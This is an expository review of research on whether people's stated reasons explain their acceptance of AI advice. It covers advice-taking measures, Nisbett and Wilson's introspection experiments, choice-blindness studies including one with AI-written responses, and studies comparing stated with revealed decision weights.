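# How Far Self-Reported Reasons Explain Why People Follow AI Advice

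## What it means to explain why someone followed AI advice

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, describe this as the dominant way of deploying predictive AI alongside human experts. The datasets they gathered include dermatologists judging skin lesions, doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies, and participants predicting whether someone will be arrested again. To learn when people accept such advice and when they overrule it, researchers often ask them. A stated reason, which some researchers call a rationale, is what a participant says or writes in reply. An AI explanation, by contrast, is the justification that the AI system displays with its advice.

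Psychologists have doubted since at least the 1970s that people's stated reasons explain what they did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people can be unaware that something has affected their response. But whether a stated reason is right depends on which question it answers, and "why did she follow the advice?" combines several questions.

### The standard study

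Most experiments use the judge-advisor system, which psychologists first developed to study advice between people. The participant, who is the judge, answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language and, as a check that they had read it, had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again.

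The numerical version works the same way. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play a city manager who forecasts quantities for municipal tasks. Each player made a first forecast, received a number labeled as coming from a company's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and submitted a final forecast.

In a one-step design, the participant sees the case and the advice together and decides once. This is closer to how many people get AI advice at work, but the researcher has no record of what the participant thought before seeing the advice.

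### Agreement and influence

Agreement means that the final decision matches the advice. Influence is the difference between the decision a person made with the advice and the one they would have made without it. If a doctor has already settled on "benign" and then reads that the AI also classified the case as "benign", her decision agrees with the advice, but the advice didn't change it.

People's final answers can match the AI's far more often than people switch to the AI's answer. In the data of Berger and colleagues, the person's first answer differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In 21% of all cases the AI disagreed and was right, and people then adopted its answer 34% of the time. In another 13% it disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. People therefore switched to the AI's answer in roughly 10 of every 100 cases. Yet their final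 answers would have matched the AI's in about 76 of every 100, assuming those who agreed at the start kept their answers. Using the 76 to measure the AI's influence would overstate it by a factor of more than seven.

Studies of generative AI have an extra difficulty because the advice is a text, which a participant's answer can match to varying degrees. Participants in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) wrote plans and could request an AI's suggestion first, which they did 81% of the time. The study measured reliance by cosine similarity, a score for how alike two texts are once a program has turned each into a list of numbers. A high score may mean that the participant borrowed from the AI, or that the task has an obvious answer which both of them found. The plans of people who declined the advice are an imperfect baseline, because those people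 were more confident in themselves to begin with and may plan differently for that reason.

To tell whether advice influenced a decision or merely agreed with it, a researcher needs some estimate of what the person would have decided without the advice. For yes-or-no decisions, the usual measure is the switch rate, the share of cases in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Based on Berger and colleagues' figures, the switch rate is about 10% across all cases and a little under 30% across cases in which people initially disagreed with the advice. The second rate is more informative about how people respond to opposing advice.

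For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first estimates 100, the AI advises 140, and she settles on 110, she has moved 10 of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she kept her first estimate, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. In some rounds of the city manager game, Liu and Sinchaisri gave players advice from both AI systems at once. Players put some weight on each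 recommendation and roughly a third on their own first forecast.

The formula does not always give a meaningful weight. If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero, which happened for 2.33% of the answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, an experiment that compared patients with schizophrenia and a control group. If the two are merely close, a small adjustment can produce an absurd weight. For example, someone who starts at 100, receives advice of 101 and then answers 103 has a weight of 3. A researcher can drop the rounds with small gaps and limit the remaining values to between 0 and 1. This is sensible, but it makes a person who moved away from the advice look like one who ignored it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes, with reference to earlier work by Soll and Larrick, that the mean can also mislead. If three people in ten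 adopt the advice completely and seven ignore it, the average weight is 0.3, even though none of them gave the advice that weight.

Both measures rest on the assumption that a participant's first answer is what her final decision would have been without advice. But she might have changed her mind on a second look even if no advice had come. She may also stick to an answer because she has already given it. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring on the first estimate among the proposed explanations of why people underuse advice. If participants do anchor this way, the two-step design may understate how much the same advice affects someone who sees it straight away.

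A separate group that never receives advice avoids both problems. Suppose 35% of people choose option B unaided, and 60% choose B when the AI recommends it. Agreement is then 60%, but the average influence of the advice is 25 percentage points. If the researcher asks everyone in that 60% why they chose B, all of them can give an answer, probably a sensible one. But assuming the advice put nobody off B, more than half of them would have chosen it anyway. The comparison cannot identify them because it measures only the average effect.

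The choice of measure also changes what counts as good use of AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review how studies score "appropriate reliance", meaning that people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. An older scoring method uses only the advice and the final decision, so a participant gets credit for ending up on the AI's correct answer even if she had that answer from the start. A newer method, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, counts only the cases where the participant's first answer conflicted with the advice. Each method appears in 10 of the 22 studies in the review.

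### Three questions in one

Explaining why someone followed AI advice involves three questions. Did the advice change the decision? If so, which feature of the advice changed it, such as its content, the AI's stated accuracy, the explanation, or the screen layout? And what thinking led from that feature to the decision?

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) show how much the answers can differ. In their experiment, 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and the other on technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments, which agreed for some cars and conflicted for others. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or conflicted, so agreement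 did not make the advice more likely to be correct. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, but seeing a conflict made no difference to their decisions.

The researchers varied the display and held the AI's accuracy constant, so the result shows a good deal about which feature mattered but much less about what participants were thinking. Mishra and colleagues interpret it as people treating agreement as proof, and they may well be right. But the same rise in adherence would appear if participants stopped inspecting the car once they saw two matching verdicts, or if they felt awkward about overruling two assessments when they would have overruled one. Asking participants for their reasons seems the natural way to choose between these accounts, provided that they know the answer and are asked the right question.

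### Reasons that justify, reasons people act on, and causes

The word "reason" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that favour an action, reasons that motivate the person and reasons that explain what the person did. In its example, Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing, since she is innocent and infidelity would hardly justify murder anyway. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the killing is explained by the fact that he believes in it, which plays no part in his own deliberation.

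Everyday cases have the same structure. Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, describes Fred, who gives to charity because he is generous, although his generosity is not what he sees in favour of giving. Angie missed a party because she forgot about it, but forgetting was not her motive. Alvarez adds that justifying, motivating and explaining are roles, and one fact can fill several of them. For example, Jess's operation tomorrow justifies fasting when a nurse gives it as the reason she should fast, and explains why she is fasting when she mentions it while turning down dinner.

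When someone follows AI advice, three different things can fill these roles. Suppose a participant in a study like the one on used cars leans towards calling a hatchback overpriced. The AI rates the price as fair, the screen shows that the AI's two assessments agree, and she changes her answer to "fair". When the researcher asks why, she writes that the car looks well kept for its age. Suppose also that she would have stayed with "overpriced" if the screen had hidden the two assessments.

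Her decision is justified because the AI is right about three cars in four and she, let us say, is right about fewer, but this never crosses her mind. If her answer is true, she acted on the condition of the car. An experimenter who varied the screen would find that the visible agreement caused her decision. That agreement doesn't justify the decision, because in this set of cars it doesn't indicate whether the AI is right.

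Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, would resist the conclusion that the car buyer's answer is false. He describes a Professor Moody, who believes that he grades essays purely on merit, although his moods determine whether a given reference strikes him as imaginative or pedestrian. On Sandis's account, the mood explains why Moody took certain things about the essay to count for or against it, but he still acted on those things, so the mood is not his "real reason" for the grade. The car buyer may be in the same position: the matching assessments made the car look better kept to her, and she acted on how it looked. Sandis accuses Nisbett and Wilson of conflating "reasons for" a choice with "reports of influence". He points out that the colour of a package can be the reason why a shopper chose a product without being *her* reason for choosing it.

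This is a fair complaint about how researchers word their questions, but it helps the participant more than the researcher. Someone who wants to know what will happen if the screen changes learns little from hearing that the participant sincerely cared about the car's condition. The defence also works only if she really acted on the car's condition, which is a substantial claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who has two reasons to vacuum early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but who acts on only one of them. Cases like this were central to the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that the reasons people act on are causes of their actions. If he was right, "I went by the condition of the car" is a causal claim. It is false if she accepted the advice because of the matching assessments and thought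 of the car's condition only when asked, even though her final answer and her written reason would be the same. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of this kind a confabulation.

### What participants report, and what they claim by it

Self-reports about a decision come in several forms, and they commit the participant to different things.

| Form | Typical question | What the answer claims |
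|---|---|---|
| Open rationale | Why did you choose this answer? | The person acted on the consideration she names |
| Importance rating | How important was the mileage, from 1 to 7? | The feature counted this much in the decision |
| Influence rating | How much did the AI's advice affect you, from 1 to 7? | The advice changed the decision, by roughly this much |
| Counterfactual report | What would you have answered without the AI? | The person would have given this answer in a situation that did not occur |

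The counterfactual report is the most exact. If the participant who ended on 110 says she would have answered 100 without the AI, she puts its influence at 10. A researcher can compare that figure with her first estimate, if it was recorded, or with the answers of a group that received no advice. An influence rating addresses the same question but has no unit. Nobody knows whether a 5 out of 7 should correspond to a weight of advice of 0.25 or 0.6, so such ratings are better for ranking decisions or people than for measuring the size of an effect.

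When participants rate a factor's importance, they may be describing what caused their decision or what would justify it. A participant who gives mileage a 7 may mean that it influenced her, or that a sensible buyer ought to look at it.

Open rationales leave things out. A participant who writes about the car and never mentions the AI has not denied that the AI influenced her, since she may have taken the question to be about the car. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues that people want to meet an obligation to explain their attitudes knowledgeably, by the reasons that motivated them. If she is right, participants asked "why?" will tend to give considerations that favor the decision, even when the researcher hoped to hear about the screen layout.

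Many questionnaires in this field do not ask people why they followed advice. For example, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) includes the item "I can trust the information presented by the advisor" and also measures whether participants intend to use the advisor again. The answers record an attitude and an expectation, which may help predict what people do but do not give a reason for any particular decision.

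Subjective measures are common even among researchers who also measure behaviour. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for work published since 2018 and kept 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, which researchers compute from decisions. Twenty of these studies also used subjective measures. Common ones were confidence in one's decisions (8 studies), a standard questionnaire on trust in automation (5), mental demand (5), and perceived trust, usefulness and understanding (4 each). Among the behavioural measures, 16 studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, 8 the agreement rate and 8 the switch rate. Twenty studies used the two-step design and 4 used the one-step design, with some using both.

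Raees and Papangelis warn that subjective measures do not confirm reliance, because a person may distrust a system and still have to depend on it. They excluded studies without an objective measure, so their count does not show how many studies use questionnaires alone.

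## The view that stated reasons are theories made up afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people are usually guessing when they explain their own choices. A man asked for his mother's maiden name recalls it at once, but if asked how he found it, he can only say that it came to him. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people are just as unaware of how they reach judgments and choices, even though they can offer explanations for them. For example, a man may say he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On this account, he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, found a plausible answer, and perhaps checked that no one he strongly disliked was there. The check draws on private knowledge, but he never observes how the guests affected his mood.

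On this view, a stated reason is a causal theory that people apply to themselves much as they would to a stranger. Some of these theories are explicit rules, such as stopping because the light changed. Others are assumptions that a culture shares, or patterns that people believe they have noticed in themselves, such as being grouchy after a bad round of golf. Many may be true in general, but people go wrong when they apply them to a case where something else was the cause.

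Nisbett and Wilson expected many stated reasons to be correct, because sometimes the real cause comes easily to mind, seems plausible and has few plausible rivals. For example, a man who dislikes a stranger who has just hit him will correctly give the blow as his reason. Anyone who saw the blow would give the same reason, so Nisbett and Wilson did not count a correct answer as evidence of introspection.

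They also predicted that people would be least likely to recognize and report influences that seem absurd as reasons for liking something, such as an option's position, its place in a sequence and many kinds of anchoring. If this holds for AI advice, participants would readily cite the AI's accuracy or explanation, but seldom the recommendation's position on the screen, regardless of which had influenced them.

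### Influences that people denied

In their best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson ran a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by inspected four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which pair was of the best quality, and explained their choice. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. In another survey, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also favoured the right-hand end. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. The researchers had found the effect by accident, while trying and failing to show that the smell of a garment influences people.

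In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were chosen to prompt particular answers in a later word-association test. For example, learning "ocean–moon" was meant to make a student more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mothers use it. These explanations were probably true for some students, since half of those who gave a target answer would have given it without the pairs.

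When the researchers asked directly whether the word pairs had affected them, about a third of the students said they probably had. To test whether this reflected partial awareness, Nisbett and Wilson compared the number of students who reported an influence on each target word with the estimated number who had been influenced. The first number ranged from 0 to 244% of the second. For some words, no one reported an influence that had occurred, and for others, far more students reported one than the estimated number influenced.

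The experiment closest to advice-taking is an unpublished one that Nisbett ran with Borgida and Tversky. Sixty students estimated how the average student had behaved in three psychology experiments, and some first learned what one randomly chosen participant had done. Their estimates moved strongly towards that participant's behaviour in some conditions and not at all in others, yet the students reported relying on it moderately in every condition. If people rate the influence of AI advice in the same way, their ratings will describe how much weight advice of that kind usually deserves.

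People also named causes that had no detectable effect. In one study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Removing a description of the messy crib changed the emotional impact that readers reported by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another study, a power saw ran outside the room while students watched a documentary. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. Poor focus also had no detectable effect, and only 27% of the students who watched the film out of focus said it had one.

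Nisbett and Wilson also cited an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973) on whether people notice that someone has changed their mind. High school students gave their opinions in a questionnaire on 30 social issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools. A week or two later they discussed busing in groups of three who had agreed at the start, plus a fourth student whom the experimenters had primed to argue the other side. Most of those who had favoured busing came out against it. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original opinion, warning that they would check the answers against the first questionnaire. On average, the students who had turned against busing wrongly recalled that they had opposed it all along. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their opinions accurately.

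None of the persuaded students said that the discussion had changed their view. This gives reason to doubt counterfactual reports. A participant in an AI study has an easier task in one respect, because she usually gave her first answer moments before rather than a week or two earlier.

These experiments cannot show how often people are wrong about themselves, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected participants to be mistaken, as they acknowledge. They add that their own predictions of which stimuli would matter were no better than the participants' reports, so even psychologists who were looking for the influences had trouble identifying them. They also concede that the factor they varied may have been a lesser cause, so someone who named another factor could have been right. They concede too that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking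 foolish.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, raised the related objection that participants pick up on what an experimenter seems to expect. The film study is open to this objection because the experimenter apologised for the poor viewing conditions before asking whether they had affected the ratings, which would encourage participants to say yes. The objection explains the stocking study less well, because the interviewer's question would also have encouraged a yes, but people said no.

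The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends the shoppers on other grounds. It argues that introspection can reveal a person's decision-making process but not the psychological causes of that process, which sceptics wrongly expect it to reveal. It also argues that sceptics confuse introspecting with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and took the last one because it looked the sheerest, without knowing why it looked that way.

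The argument may well successfully defend introspection, but, like Sandis's defence of the car buyer, it does so by giving up the part of the answer that a researcher usually wants.

### Comparing participants with outsiders

If participants work out their reasons from shared theories, as Nisbett and Wilson propose, then outsiders who never made the decision should guess the same reasons, whether or not those reasons are correct. Nisbett and Bellows ran this stricter test, which Nisbett and Wilson describe in their article.

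Female participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors independently. Four were in the file: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the participant expected to meet her. Each participant rated how much she liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed. Then she rated how each factor had influenced each judgment.

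The outsiders, who did not see the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was quite attractive would influence their liking for her. The experimenters calculated the real effect of a factor as the average rating from readers whose file included it minus the average from readers whose file did not. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

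| Judgment | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses | Participants' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants correctly reported what had shaped their judgments of intelligence, but the outsiders did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson had expected this, because the culture has fairly clear rules about what counts as a sign of intelligence. For the other three judgments, participants' reports bore almost no relation to the real effects, and the outsiders were wrong in the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that psychologists should stop treating a correct report as proof of awareness, and that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could say from a general description.

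Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one per factor, so the exact figures mean little. Adair and Spinner also objected to using the similarity between participants and outsiders as evidence at all. Two people can reach the same answer in different ways, and the match on intelligence is what one would see if participants knew their reasons and outsiders guessed well. The other three rows are harder to explain this way, because it would be odd for participants with private information to make the same mistakes as outsiders.

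In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller criticized both the theory and the statistics. They argued that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their thesis in a way that made it impossible to refute, and had never defined the "processes" to which people lack access. As MacCoun (1983) explains in *In Search of Introspection*, a defender of the thesis can say that an accurate report described the content of a thought and that an inaccurate one failed to describe the process. This is a fair criticism of the broad claim about processes, but it applies less to the comparison with outsiders, because the participants could have turned out to be more accurate than the outsiders.

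The statistical objection was that Nisbett and Bellows had averaged over people before comparing reports with effects. Suppose the coffee incident raised liking by one point in half of the readers and made no difference to the rest. The first half report that it made no difference, and the second half report that it lowered their liking by a point. The average effect is then plus half a point and the average report is minus half a point, so the readers appear to know nothing about how the incident affected them. But every reader who was swayed gave a higher answer than every reader who wasn't. The readers all share a mistaken belief about spilled coffee, but each also knows something an outsider couldn't guess about whether the incident swayed them.

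Smith and Miller obtained the original data and compared each reader's reports with her own ratings. By MacCoun's account, they found small but significant correlations, in that readers who called a factor influential tended to have given above-average ratings for it. Smith and Miller called this clear evidence of access to mental processes, but the correlations don't support so strong a claim. A reader who knows she gave the applicant a high score may infer from her own rating that the attractive appearance must have helped, and the same correlation would appear. Nobody read the file both with and without a given detail, so its effect on any one reader can't be determined from the data.

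Several critics also thought this design was unfair to participants. A person who sees only one version of a file has nothing to compare it with, and the experimenter cannot find the effect from one version either. In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm objected to concluding that people do not understand their own behaviour merely because they fail to identify the variable an experimenter manipulated.

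Nisbett and Ross defended the between-subjects design in 1980 by remarking that "life itself has a between design" (quoted in MacCoun). Students get a warm instructor or a cold one, never both versions of the same instructor. Much AI use is similar, since most people see one interface and never learn how they would have decided with another. But someone who has worked through fifty cases with an AI, agreeing with it on some and overruling it on others, has had a chance to notice patterns that someone who has read a single file has not.

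MacCoun reviews experiments from the early 1980s that gave each person many cases and produced mixed results. White had people rate their liking for 32 fictitious characters and report what had influenced them. Those who reported after each judgment were more accurate on three of five traits than those who reported a week later. This advantage disappeared when White averaged across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had done. Wright and Rip asked high school students and their parents to rank 32 hypothetical colleges. Participants described their own priorities more accurately than their relatives did.

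Weiss and Brown found the opposite. Women in their study recorded their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. The women's beliefs about what affected their mood differed widely from statistical estimates of those effects and were almost identical to the beliefs of outsiders. Much later, Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, partly repeated the Nisbett and Bellows experiment. Self-reports matched the real effects only in a condition they had added, in which participants memorised the information. More recent comparisons with observers have been more favourable to participants, but the early ones did not settle the question.

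### Why guessing feels like remembering

The theory has to explain why people who are guessing feel they are remembering. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that people know a great deal about themselves that others don't, such as their past, their plans and what they are paying attention to. They can easily mistake this for knowledge of how they decide. They also rarely find out when their explanations are wrong. An insomniac who blames stress will always find something stressful in his life, and if he sleeps well during a stressful week, he can suppose the stress exhausted him.

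The psychologist Emily Pronin has studied how people's confidence in introspection leads them to judge their own bias differently from other people's, which she calls the introspection illusion. People look for bias in their own thoughts and intentions, find none, and take that as good evidence that they are unbiased, but they judge whether someone else is biased by what that person does. In experiments that Pronin published with Matthew Kugler in 2007, people still saw others as more biased than themselves even when they had access to the others' introspections.

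If the illusion extends to AI advice, participants will sincerely report that they weighed a recommendation on its merits, while suspecting that everyone else accepts recommendations without weighing them. Pronin's finding means that a participant's certainty adds little support to her report, though it does not show that the report is false. It also means that she might be more sceptical of the same statement from a colleague.

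### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Nearly thirty years after Nisbett and Wilson's article, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, observed that it was widely cited but that hardly anyone had tried to improve on it. The comparison with outsiders had stalled over disagreements about what "access" and "process" meant. Researchers also couldn't say what a genuine introspective report looks like, so they had nothing to compare a suspect one with.

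The same group had already used a card trick to produce suspect reports on demand, in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). The experimenter holds up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant points to the one she finds more attractive. The experimenter has hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. He lowers the pictures and slides the copy from behind her chosen photograph across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant picks up the face she rejected, and he asks her why she chose it.

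Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces and explained six choices, three of them after a swap. They noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Including participants who said later that something had been wrong, Johansson and colleagues put the detection rate at no more than 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than people with two or five seconds. It made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. The researchers call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

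Participants who missed a swap went on to explain a choice they had not made. Three raters, who did not know which choices were real, judged how emotional, specific and certain each explanation was, and found no difference between explanations of real choices and swapped ones. Some explanations could not have been true. For example, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say that he picked her for her dark hair. Such cases show that a particular person's stated reason was false. The stocking experiment shows error only in the pattern of choices across a group, so any given shopper may have been right.

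In their 2006 study, Johansson and colleagues looked for subtler differences, using explanations from 80 new participants who had noticed 27.5% of the swaps. They compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 of swapped ones, counting hedges, pauses, laughter, pronouns, verb tenses and many other features. They had expected huge differences but found only two small ones, both only in the condition where the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute. There, explanations of real choices contained slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for the number of comparisons, and neither appeared in the recordings from 2005. The same methods found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences in how people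 talk.

Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of such results, in which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting has to be argued for, but the swaps don't require that reading. A participant may choose a woman for her smile, know that this is why, and a few seconds later lose track of which face she pointed to. She then explains the photograph in her hand because the experimenter treats it as her choice. Her explanation is false, but she had a reason for her original choice and knew it when she chose. Some of the recorded explanations support this account. Some participants holding a photograph of a solemn face said they had chosen it because the woman smiled, which was true of the face they had actually picked.

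Whether people notice a swap also depends on more than how well they know their preferences. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people very confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when an incorrect action had led to them. People evidently keep track of their movements as well as their reasons, so a sleight of hand that leaves the movements undisturbed removes one of the cues they rely on.

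The warning for researchers who collect stated reasons is therefore narrower than the radical reading. A person may give a fluent, detailed and confident reason that played no part in their choice, and nobody has found a way to tell from the wording.

### The same trick with AI responses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, moved the swap from faces to AI-written text. Fifty people on the research platform Prolific each saw 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair, a task developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. After some choices, participants saw a single response on a new page, were told they had picked it as the better one, and were asked why. In four of the 20 trials, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

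Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). In one swap that drew no objection, the participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rival answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as specific and accurate, citing the claim about brightness.

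The sample is even smaller than 200 swaps suggests. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86 to 94% for the share of unnoticed swaps, which treats each swap as independent. But each participant had four swaps, and only 11 of the 50 participants ever objected to one. Nine of the 39 who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Either they had noticed and kept quiet, or the questionnaire prompted them to work it out. In both cases, the 9% includes only objections, so it is a lower bound on how many people realised that something was off.

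Wu also sorted the justifications by the text they described. In 21% of the swaps, the justification matched the swapped-in response, which is full confabulation. In 34.5% it matched the response the participant had originally chosen. In 35.5% it was too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"), and the remaining 9% were the objections. Language models did most of this sorting, with manual checks, so the shares are approximate.

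These figures cast less doubt on stated reasons than the 91% rate of unnoticed swaps does alone. When the justification for an unnoticed swap could be traced to one of the two texts, it described the response the participant had actually preferred about 62% of the time. Most of these people seem to have remembered what they liked and written it down without noticing that the page showed something else. But what they remembered may not have caused their choice. A participant who recalls that the winning answer had more detail about Columbus may have picked it because it was longer or on the left.

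The participants in Wu's experiment also received no advice. They judged two unfamiliar texts in which they had no stake, and they could not look back at the texts when asked to justify their judgment. A doctor who has accepted or overruled an AI's reading of a scan has the scan in front of her and usually has her own view of it, so she may be much harder to fool.

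## The view that people often know what moved them

The sceptical experiments mostly tested whether people would notice an influence they had no reason to look for, such as the position of a pair of stockings on a table. In many ordinary choices, though, people are aware of the factors they are considering. Someone looking for a flat knows she is comparing the rent, the size and the commute, although she may not know how much each one affected her decision.

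Researchers can check whether people know what moved them by comparing a feature's stated weight, which is how much a person says it counted in her choices, with its revealed weight, which is how much it counted as estimated from the choices themselves. They can estimate the revealed weight if the feature varies from one choice to the next. If a renter says that size hardly mattered but takes the larger flat nearly every time, whatever the rent and the commute, her stated weight for size is too low.

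### Choosing homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of them, 723 participants each made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes, and then reported how they had chosen. The other 421 people were observers who tried to work out how someone else had chosen.

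In two of the studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third, the options were real films, rated on attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. Every choice appeared as a table, and participants had to wait seven seconds before answering, which encouraged them to read it. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices". They also ticked the attributes they had cared about and named the one they had used most.

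Participants reported their method as well as their weights. The textbook method is to multiply each attribute's value by its weight, add up the results and take the option with the higher total. Morris and colleagues also considered three shortcuts: using a single attribute, treating several attributes as equally important, and registering only which option is better on each attribute, ignoring by how much. For example, if homes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, the textbook method scores a home of 2,000 square feet at 0.5 for size and one of 1,600 at 0.3, while the last shortcut scores them 1 and 0. Some shortcuts can be combined, which makes six possible methods.

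To find the revealed weights, the researchers calculated which weights would make a participant's 100 choices most probable under each method, allowing for the occasional choice of the worse option. They then estimated how probable each method was, given those choices. A flexible method got less credit for fitting well, because it could have fitted almost any pattern. The final revealed weights were an average over the six methods, with more probable methods counting for more. As a check, the researchers simulated choosers with known weights and methods. The procedure recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of the simulated choosers.

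Morris and colleagues found that only about 40% of their participants used the textbook method. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they may have marked some truthful reports as mistakes.

For each participant, the researchers correlated the nine stated weights with the nine revealed weights. The table shows the average correlations and the share of participants who described their method correctly in every respect.

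| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average for the three attributes with the highest weights | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Described the full method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row excludes participants who relied on one attribute, because they get a near-perfect correlation just by naming it. About half of the participants in the home studies chose this way, compared with 15% in the film study, but leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly. The third row shows that participants did not get their scores merely by knowing which attributes they had ignored, although a correlation over three attributes is a very rough measure for any one person.

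People evidently knew less about how they had combined the factors than about which ones had counted. Guessing would have produced a fully correct answer about how they combined them one time in six. Participants did two to three times better than that, but most still got something wrong.

Decision scientists had expected a lower correlation. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 of them, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32. The experts were therefore too pessimistic about weights, at least in this task, but their average forecast for method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

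Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers tested several traits that might explain the differences, including scores on a self-reflection and insight questionnaire, an attention test and a reasoning test, as well as experience with the kind of choice being studied. None reliably predicted accuracy. Asking participants how well they know themselves will therefore do little to help researchers identify whose reports to trust.

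### Participants against people who watched them

Morris and colleagues also made the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had called for, but gave the outsiders far more information. Each observer was paired with one earlier participant and saw all 100 pairs of options. For each pair, the observer learned which option the participant had chosen and had to click on it too. The observer then answered the same questions about the participant's weights and method and, unlike the participant, received a bonus for accuracy.

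The participants still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Participants were also 24 to 35% more likely than observers to describe the full method correctly.

The observers' score of 0.63 means that a careful onlooker can recover much of what a renter reports, so participants may also have worked out part of their answers from their own choices. But participants knew something more, and Morris and colleagues think introspection is the likely source. They grant that participants might instead have drawn on knowledge of their own habits. Someone who lives in Manhattan might infer that she is unusually willing to give up space for location. If so, observers who resembled the participant should have done better, and so should participants with more experience of renting or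 choosing films, but neither group did. These are fairly weak tests, since two people of the same age, sex and race can have very different habits.

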